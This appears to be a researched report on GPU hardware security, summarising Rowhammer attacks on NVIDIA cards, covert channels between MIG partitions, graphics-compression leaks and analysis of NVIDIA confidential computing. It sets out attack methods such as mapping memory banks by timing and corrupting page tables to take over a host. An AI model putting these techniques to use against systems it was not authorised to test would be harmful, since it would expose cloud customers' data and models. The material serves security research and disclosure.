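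For GPUs, chipmakers and cloud operators would benefit most from disclosure. Someone who buys a GPU can't redesign its memory controller, though they could choose a different product. Chipmakers may not know everything about the memory they buy. Minesh Patel and colleagues say that memory manufacturers may refuse to reveal some details, including how target row refresh works, even to customers who sign confidentiality agreements. If so, GPU vendors can't be assumed to have full documentation for memory, one of the parts most exposed to Rowhammer. Large buyers of the specialised memory in AI accelerators may get more cooperation, since AMD and SK Hynix worked together on the technology behind that memory's standard.

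The trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, in *DRAM's Whac-A-Mole Security Crisis*, sees no indication that manufacturers will change their policy.

### Who pays for a flaw that nobody can find

Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, argue that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. Systems are especially likely to fail when the people protecting them don't suffer the full consequences of failure. Chipmakers are often in this position. If someone uses a GPU flaw to steal a customer's data, the customer suffers most of the harm, and the chipmaker may lose nothing unless the cause becomes public.

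Suppose, as a made-up example, that a $300,000 testing project would find a flaw before a chip goes on sale, and that the vendor would lose $2 million if the flaw became public later. If the chance of that is 50%, the project saves the vendor $1 million on average and is worth doing. If secrecy cuts the chance to 5%, the average saving falls to $100,000, and a vendor that cares only about money cancels the project. Customers may still be in danger, because an attacker who finds the flaw has good reason to keep it quiet.

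In the experience of Anderson's team, makers of security products preferred to keep quiet about bugs and released patches only when something like television coverage forced them to. One vendor spent a nine-month grace period before publication arguing about which department was to blame. Blame is even easier to avoid when several companies contribute to a product. Anderson noted that smartcard suppliers tried to push liability onto one another, and that obscure designs made this easier. An AI accelerator also combines parts from several companies, so a bit flip could lead to the same argument between the chipmaker and the memory manufacturer.

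Memory manufacturers have improved their defences without publishing them. *Phoenix* (Meyer, Jattke and colleagues, 2026) reverse-engineered the hidden defences in DDR5, the current standard for computer memory, and found considerably fewer blind spots than in DDR4. But outsiders had already publicly broken the older defences, so the improvement may be a response to that publicity. The researchers still bypassed the DDR5 defences, and they urged manufacturers to stop relying on secret protections, according to Kaspersky.

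The best reply to the incentive argument is that some vendors are hurt by their own flaws. Google and Amazon run most of their own accelerators, so an attack on a TPU or Trainium chip could interrupt their services and drive away cloud customers. Big buyers of NVIDIA's GPUs can also demand answers in private. The argument is therefore strongest when the vendor is further removed from the victim, as memory manufacturers are, or when the customers are small and have no bargaining power. Legal liability might also improve incentives more directly than a public manual would, because vendors would have to pay damages even if they kept their designs secret.

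### What a buyer can check

Buyers also have to decide whether to believe what a vendor tells them. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that mistakes that open an unwanted route into a system don't show up in normal use, so they thought people had to inspect software line by line and examine hardware physically. Normal use doesn't reveal functions added on purpose either. A customer can run a GPU for years without learning whether an undocumented command gives someone access to its memory. Attestation wouldn't reveal such a command, because it only identifies the firmware.

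Vendors' assurances have been wrong before. Loughlin, Saroiu and colleagues note in *Stop! Hammer time* that memory manufacturers said their defences prevented Rowhammer, and researchers then got past them. Even an accurate statement may not help buyers much. After researchers demonstrated GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA GPU, The Hacker News quoted NVIDIA as saying that the risk "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings". A buyer who doesn't know those details can't work out their own risk. Turning on error correction may not be enough, since *GPUThor* (2026) concerns attacks on GPUs that already have it.

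Publishing manuals would solve only part of this problem. A vendor that hid a function on purpose would leave it out of the manual, and very few buyers could compare a chip with its design. But if the manual is meant to be complete, a researcher who finds a command missing from it has evidence that something is wrong. On an undocumented chip, the same command could be a leftover testing tool, an ordinary feature or a back door.

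A vendor could instead show the design to an independent evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, but buyers would then have to trust the evaluator. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes Anderson and Moore's warning that some evaluation schemes are so badly run that approved products are less secure than randomly chosen ones.

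## How researchers recover hidden GPU memory behaviour by measurement

To test whether Rowhammer works on a particular GPU, an external researcher needs to know the memory's layout, refresh rate and defences. They also need to know how to make each read reach the memory itself and not just a cache. NVIDIA's PTX manual helps with the caches, but the researcher has to work out almost everything else by experiment before they can start looking for flaws.

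### How a microbenchmark works

Researchers start with a guess about how some hidden part of the chip works. They write a microbenchmark whose running time should change if the guess is right, run it many times, and check whether anything else could explain the result. Then they repeat the test on another chip to see how widely the result applies.

Huerta, Abaie Shoushtary and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores*, used this method on the cores, the repeated units that carry out a GPU's instructions. They wanted to improve simulators, but security researchers use the same method. One of their tests concerned registers, the small slots that hold the numbers a core is working on. They guessed that even-numbered and odd-numbered registers sit in separate banks, and that each bank can supply only one register per clock cycle. If so, an instruction that needs several even-numbered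 registers would have to wait.

To test this, the researchers put two arithmetic instructions between two readings of the chip's clock. They changed only two of the second instruction's registers, and the remaining inputs all came from even-numbered registers.

| The two registers they changed | Time in clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Both odd | 5 |
| One even, one odd | 6 |
| Both even | 7 |

Each extra even-numbered register added one cycle, as the researchers had expected. They had to write the test in SASS because a compiler might have chosen different registers. To do this, they used CUAssembler, a third-party assembler.

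Huerta and colleagues also tested another possible cause of the delay. In academic models, each core has "collector units", which hold an instruction while its inputs arrive. With such units, the time an instruction takes would vary with the number of conflicts. But on NVIDIA GPUs the compiler sets how many cycles the hardware waits for a simple result, and if the wait is too short, the answer is wrong. The researchers found that the shortest wait that gave a correct answer stayed the same however many conflicts they created, which ruled out the collector units.

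No model the researchers tried for the steps between scheduling an instruction and reading its registers fitted all their experiments, so they used one that fitted almost all of them. Even so, their simulator was a large improvement on earlier academic work, most of which relied on a design that NVIDIA launched in 2006. It predicted running times on a modern NVIDIA card, the RTX A6000, with an average error of about 14%.

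### GPUHammer

A program refers to its memory by virtual addresses. The GPU translates each virtual address into a physical address, which determines the bank (a section of a memory chip) and row where the data is stored. On a CPU, privileged software can read physical addresses, and researchers have used them to work out the rule that assigns addresses to banks and rows. NVIDIA hides physical addresses even from privileged software.

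*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) times pairs of reads to infer whether two addresses are in the same memory bank. A bank can have only one row open at a time. If a program reads from two rows in the same bank, the bank has to close one before it opens the other, so the reads take longer than they would in two different banks.

The team tried this on one RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 graphics memory. They reserved almost all of the memory, chose one address as a reference, and timed it together with each of the others. The first results were hard to use because the timings overlapped. Pairs in the same bank took about 360 to 380 nanoseconds, while other pairs took 320 to 370.

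The cause was that the memory chips surround the processor at different distances, so data takes longer to arrive from some than from others. Single reads took between 280 and 370 nanoseconds. Two addresses in the same bank are also in the same chip, so reading each one alone should take about the same time. The team therefore compared the reference address only with addresses that had similar single-read times, and the two groups separated clearly.

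The measurements gave the researchers a lookup table showing which addresses share a row and which rows share a bank. Each row held 2 kilobytes, and each bank had about 65,000 rows. They repeated the mapping on a laptop RTX 3080 and on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory. Both had half as many rows per bank, and the A100's rows were half the size. The researchers never recovered the rule behind the table, though they suspected it combines many bits of the address. They didn't need the rule, because the table stayed valid after they restarted the program or the computer.

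The team also found that the A6000 refreshed its memory about every 23 milliseconds, not every 32 as it had first assumed, which left less time to cause a flip. The pattern of which tests produced flips suggested that the memory had a defence similar to target row refresh, and that this defence could track only a limited number of rows.

Their map was still incomplete. The rows that disturbed each other most were not numbered consecutively in the table, which suggests that the memory chip arranges its rows in a different order internally. The memory manufacturer knows that order, but NVIDIA may not.

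With ECC turned off, the team tested four banks on each of the three GPUs. They found eight bit flips on the A6000, with at least one in every bank. They found none on the RTX 3080 or the A100, and couldn't determine why. Those two cards may have memory that is less prone to flips, or a different defence. The A100's memory chips also have their own error correction, which can hide single flips.

To show what a bit flip could do, the researchers attacked five image-recognition neural networks that stored their weights, the numbers learned in training, in a 16-bit format. Part of each number is an exponent, which sets its scale. Changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655.

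The team tried four of their flips. Two hit that top bit, and a single such flip cut a network's accuracy from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1% or less. The other two hit less important bits and had almost no effect. None of the flips could reach the top exponent bit of weights stored in a 32-bit format.

The attacker also had to share the GPU's memory with the victim and steer the victim's data onto a memory location prone to bit flips. Turning on ECC would have corrected these single flips, but it uses about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning work by 3% to 10%.

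Lin and colleagues reported the problem to NVIDIA on 15 January 2025 and later to the cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Google. NVIDIA confirmed the problem and asked the team to hold back their code until 12 August 2025. NVIDIA was still investigating a fix when they wrote the paper.

### Address-translation caches

A GPU translates a virtual address by looking it up in page tables stored in its memory. This takes several steps, so the GPU keeps recent translations in caches called translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) investigated whether customers who share a GPU also share these caches.

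The answer mattered because of Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), an NVIDIA feature that divides one data-centre GPU into partitions for different customers. In its documentation, NVIDIA promised each partition a separate path through the entire memory system. It listed several components that MIG divides, but not the TLBs, and it published nothing about how the TLBs worked.

Earlier researchers had studied GPU TLBs by timing, with mixed success. Lookups in adjacent TLB levels often take almost the same time, so the levels are hard to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues found that earlier studies had missed the last level on recent GPUs. One group had designed a defence against attacks on a shared TLB without knowing that this level existed, which supports the argument that defenders need more accurate information than attackers do.

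Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem with a yes-or-no test, adapted from a method other researchers had used on CPUs. They made the GPU translate an address so that the TLB held a copy of the result. They then ran an experiment that might push the copy out, changed the original entry in the page table, and used the address again. The GPU would go to the old location if the copy was still in the TLB, and to the new one if it was gone.

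To run the test, the researchers had to find and edit the GPU's page tables, whose format NVIDIA had not documented for recent chips. They worked out the format from one NVIDIA document about the older Pascal generation and from the public parts of the driver's source code. They also had to recover the encoding of a SASS instruction to test how the GPU caches translations for program code.

Researchers examined six GPUs from two generations and found that each has three levels of TLB. The table gives the number of entries in each cache and which cores share it.

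| TLB level | Turing consumer cards (GTX 1650, RTX 2080) | Ampere consumer cards (RTX 3060, RTX 3080) | Ampere data-centre cards (A30, A100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (data) | 16, one core | 16, two cores | 16, two cores |
| Second | 256, one core | 1,024, a large group of cores | 2,048, a large group of cores |
| Third | 1,024, all cores | 2,048, all cores | 4,096, all cores |

The researchers found the leak when they repeated the tests inside a MIG partition. The third level should have looked smaller there if MIG divided it, but it looked the same size, and further tests confirmed that all the partitions shared it.

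Two programs in separate partitions can use this shared cache to communicate. One sends a bit by crowding the cache, and the other detects it when its own reads slow down. The team tested this on a commercial cloud service and sent about 31,000 bits per second with about 99.8% accuracy. The rate fell to about 25,000 bits per second when the sender's partition was also training a neural network. At the higher rate, stealing a one-megabyte file would take about four minutes, and a one-gigabyte model about three days.

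The attacker needs a malicious program in the victim's partition to send the data, such as one hidden in a machine-learning library. In a preliminary test without such a program, the team correctly identified which of six machine-learning frameworks another partition was running, which is far less serious than stealing the model.

Zhang and colleagues reported the flaw in October 2022. NVIDIA said it had opened a ticket for its developers, but the team had heard nothing more by the time they published. Only NVIDIA can divide the cache in future chips. For existing chips, the team built a program that monitors for suspicious activity and disrupts it, but the program needs its own partition.

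### GPUBreach and the effects of openness

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Rowhammer to attack page tables. An attacker who can change a page table can make their own addresses point to anyone's data. But a bit flip is useful only if a page table sits on a weak spot next to memory the attacker controls, and NVIDIA doesn't document where the driver puts page tables.

The team built on published work by Zhang and colleagues, who had described the page tables' format and shown how to extract them from memory. The team could also modify NVIDIA's open-source driver to record where it placed each table. They found that the driver first puts page tables well away from users' data, but takes later ones from the same pool of memory as the data. They also found a timing signal that tells an ordinary program when the driver creates a new group of page tables, so the finished attack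 works with an unmodified driver.

Researchers used the published GPUHammer code to search an A6000's memory for bit flips. They found 34 in six banks, nine of which could redirect a page-table entry in a way useful to an attacker. After this preparation, an ordinary program could gain control of all the GPU's memory in less than 20 seconds. The researchers used that control to steal cryptographic keys from another program, although they recovered the full key in only 44 of 1,000 attempts.

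They could also take over the host computer. The driver reads data that the GPU has written, including messages from the GSP, the small processor that runs NVIDIA's firmware. Lin and colleagues read the driver's source code and found dozens of places where it used this data without checking it. An attacker who controls the GPU's memory can forge the messages and gain full control of the operating system. As in GPUHammer, the researchers assumed that ECC was off.

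The driver's source code, the earlier paper on TLBs and the GPUHammer code were all publicly available and saved the GPUBreach team work, but a criminal could have used them too. The team then released its own code.

The source code helped defenders by letting the team identify the exact mistakes and propose specific repairs, such as checking every value that comes from the GPU and keeping page tables apart from users' data. NVIDIA can make both changes in software, and others can then read the new source code to see whether it did.

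A determined attacker might have found these mistakes even if the source code had been secret, though more slowly. The driver runs on the attacker's own computer and can be disassembled. Publishing the source code did not expose the mistakes quickly. NVIDIA began publishing its kernel driver in May 2022, yet the same attack on the host worked on driver versions ranging from 545 to 580.

How much defenders gain also depends on the vendor's response. The team told NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft later. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer, and Google paid a $600 bounty. If the vendor doesn't fix the problem, customers can only follow advice such as turning on ECC, even though attackers have working code.

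### Page-migration counters and graphics compression

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studied NVIDIA's GH200, and open driver code was essential to this work too. The GH200 joins a CPU and a GPU so closely that the GPU can read the CPU's memory directly. Hardware counters record how often the GPU reads each region, and the driver moves heavily used data into the GPU's own memory. The undocumented details were how many counters there are, how the chip assigns them, and whether MIG partitions share them.

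The researchers read one piece of data until its counter was just below the level that triggers a move. Next, they read many other pieces, each of which needed its own counter. If the first piece then failed to move on time, it had lost its counter. The same thing happened when a program in a different MIG partition read the other pieces, so the partitions must share the counters.

Working out how many counters the chip had was harder. Early results suggested that they ran out at around 360 to 380 pieces of data, with no sharp limit. The team suspected that the chip assigns counters by address, but the computer was placing data at random addresses on each run. The results still varied after they switched off the randomisation of virtual addresses, so they concluded that the chip assigns counters by physical address.

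An ordinary program can't control physical addresses, so the team modified NVIDIA's driver to return data to the same physical location after each move. This let them establish that there were 256 counters, in eight sets of 32. The experiment would have been much harder with a closed driver.

Programs in different partitions could use the counters to exchange about 8,500 bits per second. The researchers could also identify, with 94% accuracy, which of ten GPU programs another partition was running, as long as the programs used the kind of memory that the counters track. They used delays in the driver, which the partitions also share, to estimate how much text a language model was processing.

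NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it didn't consider this a security issue, saying that the leak was coarse and that untrusted customers don't share NVLink, the connection between the chips. The researchers answered that their attack doesn't require a shared NVLink. NVIDIA is right that the leak reveals less than stolen data would, but this was the second undocumented structure that researchers had found MIG leaves undivided. A complete list of what MIG divides would have shown customers both gaps.

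Hidden features are also a problem on GPUs from vendors that publish more documentation. Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues studied graphics compression on Intel and AMD chips in *GPU.zip*. The GPUs compress images to reduce memory traffic, even when software doesn't request it. Both companies had published instruction manuals but treated the compression methods as proprietary.

The team had to show that this compression was happening before they could study it. They made each GPU draw four patterns and measured how much data it moved. On one AMD chip, a black image needed about 9 megabytes of memory traffic per frame, while a random image needed about 1,214 megabytes. Data can also affect a GPU's clock speed, so they monitored the clock speed to rule out that effect. They then traced the graphics software layer by layer and found that the GPU itself was doing the compression.

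The amount of traffic depends on the image, so it can reveal what the image contains. A malicious web page could use this to reconstruct parts of another page embedded in it, one pixel at a time. The researchers recovered a Wikipedia username this way in Chrome. Most sensitive websites were safe because they don't let other sites embed their pages.

Software can normally avoid this kind of leak by turning compression off for private data, but programmers can't do that for a feature they don't know about. Wang and colleagues told six GPU vendors about the leak in March 2023. One replied that the leak was not among the threats it tries to prevent, and another that software should deal with it. As of September 2023, no GPU vendor had committed to a patch, according to the project's website, *GPU.zip*.

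### What reverse engineering costs

GPUHammer and GPUBreach give the clearest figures for machine time, because both mapped and tested the same model of card. A 48-gigabyte A6000 should have 384 banks, based on the row sizes that GPUHammer measured. The last row of the table uses that number to estimate how long a complete survey of one card would take.

| | GPUHammer | GPUBreach |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping one bank | 4 hours | 30 minutes |
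| Testing one bank | 30 hours | 3 hours |
| Banks surveyed on the A6000 | 4 | 6 |
| Total for those banks | 136 hours | 21 hours |
| Estimate for all 384 banks | 18 months | 8 weeks |

The second survey took about a tenth of the time per bank. The team already had working code, and probably saved more time by running fewer kinds of test. Three of its members had also worked on GPUHammer, so a team without that experience might have been slower with the same code. Still, the difference shows how quickly the effort needed for an attack can fall once somebody has published a method.

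Attackers need to do less of this measurement than defenders. GPUBreach needed only one suitable bit flip and found nine in 21 hours. A defender has to test all of a card's memory to show that the card is safe, and even a clean result applies only to the methods they tried.

These studies used fairly modest hardware. GPUHammer used a workstation, a laptop and a cloud GPU, Zhang and colleagues used a server with one A30, and PAGE404 used GH200 machines at a research facility and a cloud company. A programmable test board that controls the memory directly would have helped. Researchers can use such boards with ordinary computer memory, but GPUHammer notes that no open-source equivalent existed for GDDR6.

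Labour was probably the largest cost. The papers have three to seven authors each, and the work requires people who understand GPU programming, memory hardware and operating systems. The hours in the table cover only running the finished programs, not the months people may have spent on failed guesses and writing the tools. AI could now automate some of that work.

Much of what researchers learn about hardware also goes out of date. Programmers have written a series of SASS assemblers, including MaxAS, KeplerAS and TuringAS, as NVIDIA changed its instruction set. Compression has changed too, and one of the GPU.zip test patterns that was almost incompressible on an older Intel chip compressed as well as a plain black image on two newer Intel chips.

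Methods for measuring GPUs stay useful longer than the measurements themselves. Zhang and colleagues used the same procedure on all six of their GPUs, although cache sizes and the way cores shared the caches changed between generations. Knowledge of the driver can stay useful even longer, because one driver supports many chips. GPUBreach found no Rowhammer bit flips on a laptop RTX 3080 or on an L4, a server GPU from the newer Ada generation, but its attack on the host computer worked on both when the flips were simulated.

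## How researchers analyse closed GPU code and confidential computing

Timing measurements can show that two customers share a cache, but they often can't show whether code handles the customers' data correctly. Suppose firmware should check the length of a message before copying it. Without the check, it takes about as long to process ordinary messages, and the difference appears only when somebody sends a malicious one. To find such a mistake, researchers have to read the code or watch what it does with data. They can now read much of the machine code that runs on an NVIDIA GPU's main cores, but the firmware and the closed part of the driver are harder to study.

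### Decoding the instructions

Researchers first had to work out how NVIDIA encodes SASS. Each early effort covered one GPU generation, and some covered only the instructions in one program. Hayes and colleagues automated most of the work and applied their method to four generations, from Fermi to Pascal.

They started with the output of NVIDIA's disassembler, which prints each binary instruction next to its text. If register 9 appears in the text, their program looks for 1001, the binary form of 9, among the instruction's bits. It may find several matches, but further examples of the same instruction narrow them down. They also flipped single bits and ran the disassembler again to see which part of the text changed. Once they knew what each bit controlled, they could generate an assembler automatically.

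The text of a GPU instruction doesn't show everything the instruction does. *CuLifter* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a matrix instruction on Turing GPUs that names four registers but uses fourteen. A similar instruction on the later Hopper generation also names four but uses 164. An analyst who doesn't know about the unnamed registers could lose track of where a program has stored a secret.

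### Translating SASS for analysis tools

*NVLift* (Wan, Tan and Tian, 2026) describes a tool that translates, or "lifts", SASS into LLVM IR, an intermediate language that many compilers and security tools use. Lifting lets researchers examine GPU programs with tools made for CPU software. They can't always use PTX instead, because some companies leave it out of their products to save space or protect their code.

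The team began by collecting existing information about SASS. Their sources included NVIDIA's short descriptions, the PTX manual, blog posts, an unofficial assembler and a microbenchmarking study. They also used documentation from the development kit for the Nintendo Switch, a games console with an NVIDIA chip. This documentation explains in detail the inputs and behaviour of each instruction in the older Maxwell generation.

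Wan and colleagues then checked their understanding with NVIDIA's debugger. They paused a program just before an instruction, put known values in its registers, ran that one instruction and looked at what had changed. For example, if an instruction multiplies two numbers and adds a third, the inputs 2, 3 and 4 should give 10.

NVLift also has to work out what type of number each SASS register contains, because the registers don't record it. For example, the same 32 bits represent 1.0 as a floating-point number (the format computers use for fractions) and 1,065,353,216 as a whole number. NVLift infers the type from instructions that work on only one kind of number, then applies the result to instructions that work on any type, such as those that copy a value.

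NVLift supports 47 of the 163 instructions in the Turing generation. Those 47 make up 88% of the 90 million instructions the team counted in 18 NVIDIA libraries. But a single unsupported instruction prevents a complete translation. If unsupported instructions were scattered at random, only about 8% of programs with 20 instructions would contain none.

The team tested NVLift on 11 small programs, including common neural-network operations. It translated all of them, but the researchers had written the programs themselves and built the translation rules around their instructions, so this was not an independent test. When they ran each translation alongside a normally compiled version of the same program, five translations gave matching results and the other six failed with memory errors. The researchers suspected that NVLift was getting some memory addresses wrong, but they had not yet traced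 the cause.

They also passed the translations to an existing decompiler, which tries to turn machine code back into something like the original source code. It produced readable code for eight of the 11 programs and crashed on the other three.

CuLifter, which came out two months later, worked on far more programs, translating all 11,977 that Zhao and colleagues tried. More than 90% of those they could test ran correctly. It supports Turing, Hopper and two versions of Blackwell. Part of the improvement may come from how it handles types. Wan and colleagues had assumed that compilers don't perform integer arithmetic on floating-point data, but Zhao and colleagues found more than 1.5 million places where a program used a value as a different type. When they turned off CuLifter's type recovery, 87% of the programs ran incorrectly.

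An error rate of up to 10% is still a problem for security research, because a bad translation can hide a real flaw or introduce one that isn't in the original code. NVLift also discards scheduling details that don't affect a program's result, so researchers can't use its output to look for timing leaks. Neither tool can translate firmware, which runs on separate processors with a different instruction set.

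### PixelVault and the risk of guessing

Even a perfect translation of one program doesn't reveal what the hardware lets other programs do to it. PixelVault, an academic system for protecting encryption keys, had to rely on guesses about this. It kept its master key in a GPU's registers, where the key was supposed to be safe even from an attacker who had taken over the rest of the computer. *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2016) showed that three of PixelVault's assumptions were false on older NVIDIA GPUs.

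| What PixelVault's designers assumed | What Zhu and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Nobody can replace a program's code while the GPU is running it from a cache | Undocumented controls can clear the cache, after which the GPU loads the altered code |
| Nobody can read a program's registers after it ends | A modified debugger can read them if a second program is still running alongside |
| A debugger can't stop a program that wasn't built for debugging | NVIDIA added this ability in a later version of CUDA |

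PixelVault's designers had tested the second assumption, but not with another program running at the same time. The third assumption was true for the CUDA version they used. Zhu and colleagues learned about many of the GPU's hidden controls from Envytools, a public reverse-engineering project, and found on their own that one control cleared part of the cache.

Zhu and colleagues concluded that complex, poorly documented hardware was "the opposite of a firm basis for security". But NVIDIA had never promised the behaviour that PixelVault relied on, so the mistake was in PixelVault's design. A manual might have prevented the first two errors, but preventing the third would have required NVIDIA to promise not to add the feature later.

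The team also loaded malicious firmware onto one of the GPU's small processors and used it to read and change the computer's main memory. Outsiders had already discovered that the processor had this access. The attacker needed to control the operating system briefly, but the malicious code was then hard to detect. NVIDIA's confidential computing now requires signed firmware, which is meant to prevent this kind of attack.

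### Reconstructing NVIDIA's confidential computing

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper GPUs. Unlike PixelVault's designers, NVIDIA controls the hardware. The customer's software runs in a protected virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts. The GPU can't read that memory directly, so data passes through a shared area that anyone who controls the host computer can see. The sender has to encrypt or sign the data before putting it there.

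Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University studied NVIDIA's confidential computing system on the H100, a Hopper data-centre GPU. Their paper, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describes three obstacles. NVIDIA's public overviews show the GPU's security processors in diagrams but barely explain what they do. Most of the relevant code is closed. The system is also complicated, because NVIDIA had to protect many existing ways of moving data, each with its own format. Better documentation would remove the first obstacle, but the complexity would remain even if NVIDIA published everything.

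The team's best documentation was NVIDIA's patents, which contain more technical detail than its white papers. But companies word patents broadly to cover many designs, so a patent doesn't establish which design NVIDIA built. The researchers therefore modified the open-source parts of the driver to record its messages to the GPU. The closed part uses OpenSSL, a public encryption library, so they substituted their own version and recorded which keys the driver used. In slides for a 2026 conference, Gu and colleagues describe the method as "infer the unknown from the known".

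The first stage of the analysis, which they call the blueprint, was to work out what each part of the GPU does.

| Part of the GPU | Main jobs in confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Checks the GSP's firmware and starts it |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees on encryption keys with the driver |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Checks signed commands, decrypts data and wipes memory |
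| Copy engines | Move large amounts of data, encrypting or decrypting it on the way |

NVIDIA has given conflicting accounts of which processor handles attestation. It attributed the job to the FSP in a 2023 talk but to SEC2 in its patents. Gu and colleagues think SEC2 is responsible and suspect that NVIDIA moved the job from one processor to the other. In their account, the certificate that identifies the GPU corresponds to the start-up code built into a third processor, the GSP.

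The researchers argue that this uncertainty doesn't affect security, since the customer has to trust both the FSP and SEC2 anyway. That is reasonable for a customer deciding whether to trust the whole GPU, but someone checking how attestation works has to know which firmware to examine. The severity of a flaw in SEC2 also depends partly on whether an attacker could use it to forge attestation reports.

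The second stage, the bootstrap, covers how the GPU starts up securely. An NVIDIA engineer had written on a developer forum that the FSP starts first, then the GSP, then SEC2. The researchers could watch the driver start the GSP, but SEC2 starts entirely inside the GPU, where they couldn't observe it. They found that the driver and GPU agree on a shared secret and use it to create 44 keys for different kinds of communication.

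They also tested the firewall meant to block the host from most of the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status. Their program read all 4.2 million positions in the relevant address range. Nearly 8% returned a non-zero value with confidential computing off, compared with 0.02% (1,042 positions) when it was on.

The firewall hides most of the registers, but the researchers couldn't determine what the remaining 1,042 do or whether any are dangerous. There may be more than 1,042 accessible registers, because the firewall returns zero for a blocked position, so an accessible register that contains zero looks blocked. Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why they have to stay accessible.

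### What the researchers found between the CPU and GPU

In the final stage, the bridge, the team examined six routes that data takes between the protected virtual machine and the GPU, assuming an attacker who controls the host.

| Route | What the attacker could learn or change | Researchers' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Could follow the activity in the command queue, and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop commands | Confirmed leak, possible partial loss of integrity |
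| Memory transfers through the GSP | Could use timing to tell large transfers from small ones | Possible timing leak |
| Reports of memory errors | Could see when a new report arrives | Low risk |
| Unified memory, which gives the CPU and GPU a common address space | Could see and change the queue that SEC2 uses during set-up | Leak, possible partial loss of integrity |
| Memory wiping | Could read the wiping commands and change the signals that report completion | Needs stronger protection |
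| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown | Closed software prevented an assessment |

NVIDIA encrypts the contents of commands sent to the GSP but not the information that manages the queue. That information includes how many pieces of the queue a command occupies, which can identify some types of command with high accuracy. Researchers timed 4,394 memory transfers and found that those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so timing could reveal something about what the GPU was doing.

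Gu and colleagues didn't report recovering a customer's data or model by any of these routes. They also didn't demonstrate the worst outcomes that tampering might have, such as a false completion signal making the driver reuse memory before SEC2 has wiped it.

Researchers are uncertain how severe some of their own findings are. In the 2025 version of their study, Gu and colleagues classed tampering with SEC2's queue as a denial-of-service attack, which confidential computing doesn't try to prevent because whoever controls the host can always turn the machine off. In the 2026 version, they called it a partial loss of integrity, though the evidence was much the same. SEC2 checks a signature on each command, which should stop it from running altered ones, but the researchers couldn't inspect the firmware that does the checking.

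The researchers' evidence is weakest for the CUDA route, which carries the data, programs and model weights that customers care about most. They saw the closed driver obtain suitable encryption keys but couldn't follow how it used them. They could only describe what NVIDIA ought to encrypt, and they labelled this part of their paper as speculation.

The team recommended that NVIDIA encrypt the queue information and make transfer timing less revealing. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper includes no company reply, CVE or severity score. NVIDIA rates vulnerabilities with CVSS 3.1, a widely used scoring system, according to its *PSIRT Policies*. The researchers noticed one improvement in newer drivers, which have separate keys for memory wiping. One of those keys was still unused, and they guessed that NVIDIA might later use it to encrypt the wiping commands.

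These results apply to a single H100. When customers combine several Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA encrypts data sent between the CPU and the GPUs but not data sent directly between GPUs, because encrypting it would reduce performance. The newer Blackwell generation also encrypts data sent between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

### What a customer can check

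A customer who rents a confidential GPU can start with attestation. The customer's software checks a chain of five certificates that leads back to NVIDIA, and queries an NVIDIA service to find out whether the company has revoked any of them. The GPU then supplies a signed report with 64 measurements, which work like fingerprints of its firmware and settings. The software compares these measurements with reference values from NVIDIA.

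A match doesn't rule out the leaks that Gu and colleagues found, because those leaks are part of NVIDIA's approved design. A customer could look for them by studying the open-source part of the driver. Checking what an attacker on the host can see is harder, because cloud customers, unlike the researchers, don't control the host. Some outside testing is possible on rented machines. For example, the security company CENSUS evaluated H100s and their attestation on Google's cloud in *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*.

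Supporters of the current arrangement could reply that attestation and NVIDIA's own reviews are enough. Customers would have to trust NVIDIA to make the chip even if the specification were public. Their main worry is usually a dishonest administrator or a hacked host, and NVIDIA designed attestation and secure start-up, which it describes in *Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, to deal with those threats. NVIDIA's reviewers can also read all the code, while few customers would have the skills to use a specification. The H100 study gives this view some support, since an outside team found exposed background information but no way to steal a model.

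That reply would be more convincing if the researchers had been able to examine the CUDA route. On the routes they could examine, NVIDIA's reviews had either missed the exposed information or accepted the exposure, and outsiders can't tell which. There is no obvious reason to think the CUDA route lacks similar gaps.

If a specification listed everything NVIDIA intends to encrypt on each route, outsiders could tell whether data was left unencrypted by mistake or on purpose. Independent reviewers with confidential access to the firmware could check more, as Google's reviewers have done for AMD's confidential computing on CPUs.

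## Did missing documentation distort the estimate of risk?

Rowhammer on NVIDIA's workstation GPUs is a good case for testing whether missing documentation leads people to misjudge how serious a known flaw is. In July 2025, the published evidence suggested that an attacker could flip a few bits on an RTX A6000 and that ECC would repair them. By August 2026, researchers knew more about how the hardware worked, and they had flipped tens of thousands of bits on the same model and taken over a computer whose GPU had ECC turned on.

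### Flip rates on one GPU model

Four researchers at the University of Toronto wrote *GPUThor*, and three of them had also written *GPUHammer*. *GPUThor* compares five attacks on the A6000, all with ECC turned off.

| Attack | Flips per bank | Flips per gigabyte | Multiple of GPUHammer's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 2.0 | 16 | 1 |
| GeForge (2026) | 2.2 | 18 | 1.1 |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 5.6 | 45 | 2.8 |
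| GDDRHammer (2026) | 94.8 | 758 | 47 |
| GPUThor (2026) | 14,311 | 114,488 | 7,155 |

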